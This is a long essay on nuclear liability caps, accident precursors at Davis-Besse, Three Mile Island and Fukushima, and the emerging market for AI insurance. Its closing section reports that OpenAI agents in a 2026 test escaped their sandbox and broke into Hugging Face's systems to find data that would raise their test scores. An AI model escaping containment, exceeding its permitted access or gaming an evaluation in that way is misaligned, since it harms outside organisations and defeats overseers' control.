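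The estimates differ so much because nobody has observed p or m. Dubin and Rothwell started from the prices that insurers charged for smaller losses and extended the pattern to much larger ones. The result depends heavily on the pattern assumed, as an invented example shows. Suppose the yearly chance of more than $100 million of harm is 1 in 10,000. If this chance falls to a tenth whenever the harm grows tenfold, the expected harm between today's cap and $1 trillion is about $41,000 a year. If it falls to a tenth only when the harm grows a hundredfold, the expected harm is about $1.7 million a year. An insurer that had seen only small claims could not easily tell which pattern was right.

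Economists also have to decide what would happen without the cap. A utility worth $10 billion still could not pay for $100 billion of harm, so most of the "subsidy" would remain.

The estimates matter for deterrence as well as for fairness. If the uncovered harm averages $600,000 a year per reactor, preventing all of it is worth only that much, so the cap can't have discouraged many worthwhile precautions. If the harm averages $22 million, the cap could have discouraged many.

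### Giving each event a probability

In 1978 an expert committee advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to analyse precursors systematically. The commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. It published the first major report in 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering.

Analysts use one of two measures. If something has disturbed the plant, such as a power cut, they calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, given everything that went wrong. If inspectors find broken equipment but nothing has disturbed the plant, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the risk of core damage during the weeks or months it lasted.

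Nuclear plant owners filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts set aside 141 after a first reading and studied the other 24 more closely. Nine of those 24 counted as precursors, and inspectors found a tenth precursor for which no owner had filed a report.

#### A storm in Iowa

On 10 August 2020 a windstorm hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with gusts that the weather service later estimated at about 130 miles an hour. It damaged all six external power lines supplying the plant. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel still needed cooling, which required electricity for the pumps and controls. Two diesel generators supplied that power for about 25 hours. While they ran, debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water system, and operators routed the water around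 it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) put the conditional probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. In the most likely path to core damage, both diesel generators would have failed, two separate systems for pumping water into the reactor would also have failed, and operators would have been unable to restore power within half an hour. This path accounted for about 35 per cent of the total probability, or roughly 1 in 3,600.

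The analysts multiply the chances of each failure along a path. With invented figures, if both generators failed in 1 storm in 180, both pumping systems then failed 1 time in 20, and nobody could restore power in time, the path would occur in 1 storm in 3,600. The real model adds the probabilities of many such paths and allows for one cause disabling several safeguards, as debris might have done by clogging both strainers.

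The estimate depends heavily on judgment, and a different team could reasonably have reached another figure. American plants keep portable pumps and generators that the commission required after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and without them the estimate would have been about ten times higher. The analysts had little evidence of how reliable this equipment was, so they assumed it would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. They also decided not to count a case as core damage just because outside power had not returned within 72 hours.

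Inspectors found no violation at Duane Arnold that was more than minor. The reactor harmed nobody as a result of the storm, and the owner had apparently behaved well, so neither tort law nor a system of fines would have made the owner pay for the event. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still learned from it, and its slides list a public webinar and a written notice that passed the lessons to other plants.

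#### Why a count can mislead

The commission recorded 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. An unweighted count therefore mostly reflects the other 72, which mattered less. The risk-weighted total is also a noisy guide to whether plants are becoming safer, because one bad storm can change a decade's figure.

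### The warning before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a false signal cut part of the water supply to a steam generator at Davis-Besse, a new plant in Ohio. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before it stuck open and let cooling water escape. The instruments showed a rising water level in one part of the system, so the operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing what had escaped. After about twenty minutes they realised that the relief valve was open, so they closed a second valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only about 9 per cent of full power, and it suffered no damage.

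Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactor, and some of its engineers understood the danger. In November 1977, Joseph Kelly proposed warning customers not to turn off the emergency pumps too soon. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. Their proposal stalled while another department considered a technical objection. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also examined the event but did not alert other plants to the operators' mistake.

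On 28 March 1979 the water supply to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, which was running at almost full power. The relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency pumps. This time more than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission under John Kemeny later published an account of the engineers' memos.

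The Davis-Besse event was a very clear precursor to the Three Mile Island accident. It had the same causes and happened eighteen months earlier. Experts had understood it and written down the remedy, a new instruction to operators. Sending the instruction would have cost almost nothing, so lack of money can't explain why nobody did.

Liability gave Babcock & Wilcox little reason to warn its customers quickly. The 1977 event had hurt nobody, and under the Price-Anderson Act the plant's owner would bear the public's claims after an accident, even though Babcock & Wilcox knew most about the danger. Its customers could still sue it for damage to their own property, and Three Mile Island's owner did so after the accident, claiming that the company should have passed on the warning. They settled in 1983 for $37 million in discounts on future services. The owner also sought $4 billion from the federal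 government because the regulator had not warned it, but an appeals court rejected the claim, ruling that such decisions were within the agency's discretion.

The precursor programme did not exist in 1977, and even if it had, its scores might not have singled out that year's event at Davis-Besse. Analysts later gave the event a core damage probability of 1 in 1,000. They scored a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California at 3 in 10, and a 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama at 4 in 10. These scores measure how close each plant came to an accident on the day, not how likely the same mistake was at other plants or how easily a warning could have prevented it. An official who read only the most alarming reports would have given Davis-Besse low priority.

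### A hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse appears seven times in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of significant precursors, more than any other plant. The last entry dates from early 2002, when workers repairing cracked nozzles on the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity beside one of them. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in water at more than 100 times atmospheric pressure. The commission estimated the added risk of core damage from this and other faults at 6 in 1,000.

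The leak had left signs for years. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of air monitors inside the building, so workers changed them every day or two, though they normally lasted for weeks. Inspectors had also seen reddish deposits on the vessel lid in 2000. The plant's managers accepted a less serious explanation for each sign.

There had been earlier precursors at other plants. Engineers found dangerous cracks in nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in early 2001, and that August the commission asked plants of similar design to inspect theirs, with the most vulnerable to finish by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait for its next refuelling stop in the spring. The commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant but agreed to a compromise date of mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy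 the cost had strongly influenced the decision.

This time the information did pass between plants, and the inspection it led to found the hole before the lining burst. But an owner with money at stake and a sympathetic regulator had reduced the safety margin.

FirstEnergy owed its neighbours no damages because none of them was hurt. But it lost about $600 million on repairs and replacement electricity while the plant was idle for two years. It also paid the commission a $5.45 million fine, and $28 million in an agreement with federal prosecutors over false statements about its inspections. A regulator can therefore make a harmless precursor very expensive, which tort law can't do. The drawback is that the prospect of such losses can encourage a firm to mislead the regulator. FirstEnergy described its earlier inspections as more thorough than they were at a time when an accurate account might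 have closed the plant.

### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

Japan's 1961 Act on nuclear compensation makes a plant's operator strictly liable for all nuclear damage, with no upper limit. The Act exempts operators when an exceptional natural disaster causes the damage, but the government did not apply this exemption after the tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down.

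A Japanese operator could therefore expect to lose everything it had. If liability caps were the main cause of carelessness, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the plant's owner, should have been more careful than American owners.

TEPCO had specific warnings about tsunamis. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake scientists said that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO used this assessment to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood about ten metres above the sea. That July a senior executive, Sakae Muto, decided to ask a civil engineering society to study the method further before the company built any defences. TEPCO gave the regulator its calculation on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

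The plant had also had a small precursor in 1991, when seawater leaked from a corroded pipe, flooded a basement and disabled an emergency generator. The leak showed what seawater would do to generators in a basement, though not how high a tsunami might be. American plants had no such flood to study, but their operators could still have asked what flooding would do to their own generators.

#### Was the company simply too poor to care?

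TEPCO had unlimited liability for the accident but could pay only about a tenth of the cost. Its net assets beforehand were roughly ¥2.5 trillion, and the government now puts the total cost at about ¥23.4 trillion. The state lent TEPCO the money to compensate victims and took a majority stake in 2012, but the existing shareholders did not lose everything.

Even so, limited assets don't explain TEPCO's decision in 2008. The government panel had put the chance of such an earthquake in any one part of the trench at about 6 per cent in thirty years, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. If TEPCO had accepted this estimate and assumed that the earthquake would flood the plant, it would have expected to lose about ¥5 billion a year of its own money. That comes to ¥100 billion over twenty years, enough to justify defences costing tens of billions of yen. Since TEPCO did nothing, its managers must have doubted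 the probability, or discounted losses that would probably come after they retired.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear governance before the accident. Asking for another study fits this description because it let managers keep the warning on file without acting on it. The request would have been a reasonable response to a disputed forecast if they had protected the generators in the meantime.

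Tohoku Electric, another Japanese operator subject to the same law, built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above the sea because one of its engineers insisted on allowing for very old tsunamis. Onagawa was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi was, and the wave there reached about 13 metres, but its reactors shut down safely. Both operators faced unlimited liability, so it can't explain why only one of them took this precaution.

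#### The suit against the directors

In 2012 a group of TEPCO's shareholders sued former directors on the company's behalf to recover its losses. Such a suit puts managers' own money at risk, when otherwise only the company would pay for a disaster. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the former directors, including Muto, to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion, then about $97 billion. The court accepted the 2002 assessment as reliable enough to require action, and found that watertight doors and walls could have prevented the disaster.

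None of the directors could pay such a sum, so they were as judgment-proof as any small firm. But managers might still be strongly deterred if they expected to lose their homes and savings to such an award.

They have less reason to expect it now. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment and ruled that the directors owed nothing. It found that the 2002 assessment was not solid enough for them to have foreseen the tsunami and stopped the reactors while they built defences. The shareholders' lawyers said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. In March 2025 that court had upheld the acquittal of Muto and another executive on charges of criminal negligence.

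TEPCO was strictly liable, so nobody had to prove that it could have foreseen the tsunami, but its directors' liability depended on whether they could have foreseen it. Two courts considered the same forecast of an event with no modern precedent at the site and disagreed about whether a careful director would have acted on it. A manager elsewhere who receives a similar forecast can read the High Court's judgment as a reason to wait for firmer evidence.

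In a related case, Japan's Supreme Court held in June 2022, on grounds of causation, that the state was not liable to evacuees for failing to order tsunami defences. The actual tsunami was larger than the one forecast and came from a different direction, so the court thought a sea wall built to the forecast would probably not have stopped it. The precursor research had identified the danger but got the details wrong, and under a fault rule such errors can defeat a claim entirely.

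### How much credit liability deserves

American reactors have become safer since 1979, and the precursor scores measure this far better than a count of accidents. The commission lists 24 significant precursors between the start of 1974 and the Three Mile Island accident. Their probabilities of core damage add up to 0.9, so one would expect about one case in those five years, and there was one. The commission lists 21 more from the accident to the middle of 2024, and their probabilities add up to 0.11 over 45 years, during most of which more reactors were running. These sums are rough, because analysts scored the early events afterwards and changed their methods over time. Two events, the Browns Ferry fire and the Rancho Seco failure, also account for more than three-quarters of the first total.

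Judging by the timing, the shared pool explains little of the early decline. Each reactor's share was at most $5 million in 1979, and Congress raised it to $63 million only in 1988, when the yearly total had already fallen from about 0.17 to about 0.01. Only four significant precursors have occurred since 1988, and the larger pool may have contributed to that later improvement. But INPO was also at work throughout that period, and the commission had rewritten its rules on training, control rooms and emergency procedures after Three Mile Island. The commission still spends thousands of hours a year inspecting each reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Every American plant is under the same liability law and the same regulator, so there is no comparison group like the one Boomhower had in Texas.

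Comparing countries also gives little evidence about the effect of liability caps. The United States capped liability and has had one serious accident at a large commercial reactor, which did little harm to the public. Japan had no cap and had a much worse accident. These two cases are some evidence against the claim that removing the cap would by itself have made owners take distant warnings seriously. They don't show that caps are harmless, because Japan also has larger tsunamis and had a weaker regulator.

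Owners also have a reason for care that does not depend on liability law, because an accident can damage their own plant. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what insurers paid to the public, and the owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. The commission later required every site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up its own reactor.

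An owner's interest in preserving its reactor gives it much more reason to prevent a meltdown than to protect the neighbours from one. Once the core has melted, the owner has lost the reactor whether or not radiation escapes, so a stronger containment building or a better evacuation plan saves it little. Liability to the public could give the owner a reason to invest in these protections, but the Price-Anderson Act caps its share at $166 million per reactor. American plants have containment buildings and evacuation plans mainly because they can't get a licence without them.

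## Whether insurance premiums can stand in for precursors

Owners of American reactors pay for liability insurance every year, even at plants that have never had an accident. A firm would also pay Weil's punitive damages before a catastrophe, but only after a smaller accident had injured somebody. The law must require firms to buy this insurance, because a firm with $100 billion gains nothing by insuring against harm above $100 billion, which it could not pay for anyway.

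### What a premium can do

If the owner of the example plant must insure against the full trillion dollars of harm, and the insurer charges exactly the loss it expects, the premium works like a direct charge for the risk. It falls from $1 billion a year to $100 million if the owner takes the best precautions.

The premium also affects managers who will have left before a disaster. A manager who scraps all the precautions saves $230 million, but the premium rises by $900 million, so profit falls by $670 million in the same year.

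Insurance premiums can stand in for precursors only if the insurer estimates the risk correctly, observes the owner's precautions, and has the money to pay the claim. The table shows how much a firm would spend on precautions each year under different kinds of insurance.

| Insurance | Firm with $100 billion | Firm with $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | $110 million |
| Full cover, premium falls as care rises | $230 million | $230 million |
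| Full cover, same premium whatever the firm does | nothing | nothing |
| $2 billion of cover, premium falls as care rises | $2 million | $111 million |

An insurer that can't observe care has to assume the firm takes none and charge $1 billion. The richer firm would have spent $110 million on care without insurance, but once insured it saves nothing by being careful. Taking less care because someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. The insurer could make the firm bear the first part of any loss, but even if that part were everything the firm owned, the firm would take only as much care as it would without insurance.

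An insurer's mistaken estimate of the risk weakens a firm's incentive to take precautions as much as the insurer's inability to observe the firm's care. If the insurer believes the plant is ten times safer than it is, a fully insured firm spends nothing on precautions, just as it would if it had made the mistake itself.

Insurers can also be judgment-proof. Regulators typically require them to hold enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). The plant's disaster is expected once in 1,000 years, so an insurer with no other large risk could meet that standard without holding any money for the disaster. Its shareholders would then have little reason to care whether it had estimated the risk correctly.

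### Requiring assets instead of insurance

The state could instead require the firm to own enough assets to pay for the disaster, a rule that Shavell compared with compulsory insurance in 2005. An asset requirement has an advantage where insurers can't observe care, because the firm knows what precautions it has taken and has its own trillion dollars at stake. The requirement would close a poorer firm whose plant was worth running, but so would compulsory full insurance if nobody sold a trillion dollars of cover.

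An asset requirement also leaves the firm to judge its own risk, so an overconfident firm could meet it and still take no precautions. Compulsory insurance replaces the firm's estimate with the insurer's, which helps only if the insurer's is more accurate. The insurer sees the same thirty uneventful years as the firm, but it may also insure other plants and employ its own engineers, and it loses money if it is too optimistic.

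For this reason Trout would not let AI developers satisfy an insurance mandate by holding assets or by using a pure captive, which is an insurance company that a firm sets up to insure only itself. A developer with a pure captive pays a premium, but no outsider has checked whether the developer is overconfident.

### Insurers' record with losses they had never seen

Trout has examined how insurers priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in the findings. According to a disclosure in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he finished the research before he joined the company, and the company did not fund it.

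#### Nuclear accidents

Trout's best evidence is a 1981 report by Chernick and colleagues, which inferred a rate of about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years from nuclear insurance premiums. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated one in 20,000. For every $100 million that insurers would pay out after an accident, the first rate justifies an annual premium of $250,000 per reactor and the second $5,000. The rates differ by a factor of 50, though Trout calls the gap two orders of magnitude. He also reports that a 1992 analysis by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows the insurers were closer to the truth.

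This is less impressive because Chernick and colleagues published two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected a meltdown that happened after the official study. A premium also has to cover the insurer's expenses, profit and uncertainty about the risk. If these made up half the premium, and Chernick and colleagues had not allowed for them, the implied rate would be one in 800.

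The commission's precursor scores offer another check. They imply 0.9 meltdowns between the start of 1974 and Three Mile Island, or about one in 350 reactor-years with roughly 60 reactors running. The insurers' figure therefore fits the 1970s well, but not the decades that followed. At one in 400, about 95 reactors running for 45 years would have had about eleven serious accidents, and American plants have had none since 1979. Reactors became safer, so a premium based on the 1970s would have been far too high for later decades.

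Nuclear insurers seem able to judge how careful an owner is without waiting for accidents. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the compulsory cover, sends engineers to inspect each site and adds a surcharge for poor results. Its ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with INPO's safety index. This agreement supports the ratings, but it doesn't show that the insurers noticed anything the regulator had missed. The insurers have also risked little on their judgment, since the pool covers not much more than it did in 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

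#### Terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost, even though smaller precursors had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. After the attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, insurers excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. O'Hare Airport in Chicago had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The danger to O'Hare can hardly have grown that much, so at least one of the two prices was badly wrong.

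Before COVID-19, insurers knew that pandemics happen, but only life insurers had worked out what one would do to their own policies. Life insurers had models of epidemics, and solvency rules such as the European Union's made them hold capital against them, so they coped fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for income lost during a closure had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Many had believed that their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

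Cyber insurers absorbed the NotPetya attack of 2017, which cost them about $3 billion, and claims that year came to only 32 per cent of premiums. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, because criminals exploited fear and the rush to remote work. This explanation treats the insurers' two worst years as exceptions, but a sceptic could reasonably include them when judging the insurers' record.

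#### Known and unknown unknowns

Trout concludes that insurers price "known unknowns" fairly well but fail with "unknown unknowns". Known unknowns are risks that insurers recognise but cannot measure precisely, such as a reactor meltdown. Unknown unknowns are risks they have not imagined, such as months of lockdown. He adds that governments and markets did not foresee the latter either. He proposes making insurers search systematically for new threats. Fear of the millennium computer bug had a similar effect in the 1990s, when insurers excluded the losses and pressed their customers to repair their software.

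It is easier to tell whether insurers had foreseen a kind of disaster after it happens than before. In 2000, insurers knew that terrorists attacked buildings but had not imagined an attack on the scale of September 11, 2001. People in the AI industry have heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, but insurers may not have thought of the way it would happen.

Profits are also weak evidence that an insurer has priced a rare disaster correctly. An insurer that charged the example plant a hundredth of the right premium would still have a 97 per cent chance of thirty profitable years. In the nuclear and cyber cases that Trout counts as successes, low limits or exclusions protected insurers from the largest losses. Premiums can therefore make a firm pay for its risk without a precursor, but the insurer still needs the information that a precursor would have provided.

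### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Legal scholars use the term "regulation by insurance" for the idea that insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz challenged this idea in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout, one of their objections is that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. If an insurer pays to make a chemical plant safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the plant a lower premium the next year. Insurers may also charge too little to win customers. Because of the winner's curse, the lowest quote may come from the insurer that most underestimates the risk, and decades may pass before a disaster reveals the error.

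Another objection is that an insurer can save money by making harm harder to prove. Some insurers have encouraged customers to go through box-ticking exercises or hide information. Trout accepts that negligence law can make this worse. Courts often judge a firm against the usual practice in its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry gains if that practice stays undemanding. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the firm was negligent.

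Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply the argument to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), using cyber insurance as a guide. Cyber insurers, they write, struggled to tell secure companies from insecure ones and so priced largely by size and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this to be harder still with AI. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reach a similar view in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. They point out that insurers can't see which AI models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to verify their customers' security.

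Trout replies that even crude pricing makes firms do less of a dangerous activity. Like a flat tax, a flat premium could lead a firm to close a plant that wasn't worth running, though it would not make other plants safer. He adds that insurers can refuse cover to a firm that lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do when they require a second step at login. This is the better reply, because an insurer can demand a second, independent alarm without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, although it does have to know which alarm matters.

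The evidence on pollution gives Trout some support. In the studies he cites, insurance did little to reduce frequent, minor pollution and sometimes increased it, but it seems to have reduced serious accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. The Texas drilling study is consistent with this. But there are many drillers and tank owners, and they have accidents often enough for insurers to learn from them.

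### The market for AI insurance in late 2026

After a year of incidents involving AI agents, many insurers are trying to find out how much AI risk they already cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Insurers charge nothing extra for silent cover, much as they charged nothing for terrorism cover before 2001.

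According to the National Law Review, a standard form introduced in January 2026 lets insurers exclude injury, property damage and certain other claims arising from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion that could apply to almost any use of AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, lawyers report in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

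Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The broker Marsh wrote to leading insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step", and it plans to steer clients towards insurers that don't use them.

Insurers sell little cover for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. OpenAI had arranged as much as $300 million for emerging AI risks, though Semafor notes that sources dispute the figure. At a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss on a $300 million policy is $300,000 a year, while the expected harm from a trillion-dollar catastrophe is $1 billion a year. Specialist insurers, which hope to sell the cover, put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

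The limits are low partly because many losses could happen at once. An Aon executive thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having large losses in the same year, but customers who share a faulty model would all have losses together.

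#### Tests in place of accidents

AI insurers have little accident data, and it soon goes out of date. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. They recommend that insurers base premiums partly on tests of how a system behaves in realistic conditions, much as cyber insurers can use staged break-ins. Some insurers already do this. A test can produce a failure on demand without hurting anyone, so it might provide some of the information that precursors provide elsewhere. But testers find only the failures they think to look for, and a dangerous system that always behaved well during tests would still get a low premium.

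Insurers also need access to the system. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that insurers can't properly assess a model closed to independent testers. Insurers may therefore have the most trouble pricing coverage for the most dangerous models.

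Insurance, like liability, can discourage a company from recording its own warnings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could strengthen the industry's voluntary safety agreement. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, he wrote, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the company's directors against lawsuits. Directors who expected this would have a reason to prevent safety problems, but also a reason to avoid having them recorded.

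#### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares to the public includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the risks it had to disclose to investors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warnings that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole industry, and that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, so these warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But they are consistent with what insurers say about their own limits.

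Thezvi estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. If the firm running the example plant had that much to lose, it would spend about $27 million a year on care, compared with the ideal $230 million. The $27 million figure may overstate Anthropic's incentive, because the company has also committed about $800 billion to computing, and its suppliers would compete with victims for whatever money was left after a disaster.

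In 2025 OpenAI discussed insuring itself through a captive, an insurer it would own, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report. A captive could set money aside for ordinary lawsuits, but it would not provide the independent estimate of risk that Trout wants from insurance.

### A narrow mandate and an industry mutual

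Trout doubts that a broad insurance mandate would achieve much. If thousands of companies had to buy $100 million policies for every kind of AI harm, insurers would compete on price, wait for claims, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed.

He proposes requiring only the few developers at the frontier to insure specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the use of AI to make biological weapons, for $2 billion or more each. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. Ordinary cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. He expects insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500 million.

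At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, as if the insurer expected to pay out the full amount once every ten to seventeen years. Much of that price would probably reflect the insurer's uncertainty about its estimate of the risk. The premium could still motivate more than the $2 million of care in the table above, but only if the insurer charged safer developers substantially less.

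Since ordinary insurers would refuse to provide cover, Trout wants developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. American nuclear operators own one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Like the reactor owners in the Price-Anderson pool, members of a mutual have reason to watch one another. They can also share the cost of safety research and lend engineers who understand the technology to the mutual. If developers didn't cooperate, the government could threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

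The nuclear comparison is encouraging but imperfect. When American utilities agreed to inspect one another's plants, most had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing other utilities how they worked. But AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A mutual insurer with five developers as members would also spread risk poorly, since one $2 billion loss would cost each member $400 million.

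Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. Investors receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. A trust holds the money from the start, so it is certain to be available for a payout. However, the bonds are expensive and provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover. Investors would also know less about a developer's systems than the developer does, so somebody would still have to assess the risk before investors could price the bond.

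### The state as insurer of last resort

Even a successful insurance market would leave most of a trillion-dollar disaster uncovered. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions of dollars are achievable by 2030, and suggest that the government cover losses above what insurers and the industry can bear, as under the Price-Anderson Act. Some industry officials have also called for a federal backstop. A free guarantee would weaken deterrence, just as the hope of a government rescue does. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, has created moral hazard. They propose that the government require premiums or security measures in return for its guarantee.

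*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government charge anyone training an AI model above a certain size a fee for each training run, based on the expected harm from disasters that no private insurer could cover. The fee resembles Viscusi and Zeckhauser's tax on oil companies, but Trout adds a way to estimate the risk. The government would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. For example, if 30 per cent of respondents put a risk at 1 in 1,000 when the group had predicted that only 15 per cent would, everyone who gave that answer would earn a reward.

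This method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, relies on people tending to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Each respondent therefore expects an honest answer to score best, as long as most others are honest too. A developer would still gain from a low fee, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. But experts who answer honestly may still all be wrong if no precursor has shown them how a system might fail.

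Like the oil tax, the fee has to fall when a developer becomes safer. Trout criticises the fees that American reactor owners once paid for government indemnity because officials multiplied a plant's power output by a fixed amount, so an owner could not lower the fee by running the plant more carefully. Yet he recommends a fee based on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the software, and his sample survey question covers only how likely a disaster is at a given amount of computing power. He mentions individual fees but doesn't explain how experts would compare two developers with equally large models. Unless they could, his fee would have the same weakness as the nuclear one.

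Trout would spend the money on safety research, dividing it among projects according to how much developers themselves contribute to each. Under the formula he adopts, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, of which the state would pay $12 million. The state would add nothing if a single developer gave $4 million. The formula favours research that several developers find useful, which each might otherwise leave the others to pay for.

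Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and capital requirements depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, so only regulation can deal with an existential catastrophe. The article is right about compensation, and Trout agrees that governments would be judgment-proof then too. But a fee the state collects beforehand can still make a developer more careful.

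The remaining difficulty is finding someone with a reason to set the fee correctly. A private insurer may lose its own money if it underestimates a risk, which encourages it to investigate, but it can't cover the largest disasters. Officials can charge for disasters of any size, but they lose no money of their own if they charge too little, and developers would press them every year to charge less.

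## What AI incidents and lawsuits have shown so far

AI developers' accidents in 2026 provided early evidence on whether anyone pays when an AI system does a small harm, and whether the payment reflects a larger risk. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Families and state governments sued over deaths and injuries that they blamed on chatbots. No court had awarded damages over the break-ins by mid-November, but those lawsuits were less than two months old, so this is weak evidence of what courts will eventually do.

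### Break-ins that cost the developers little

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports an allegation that about 700 agents took part, looking for data that would raise their test scores. They were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

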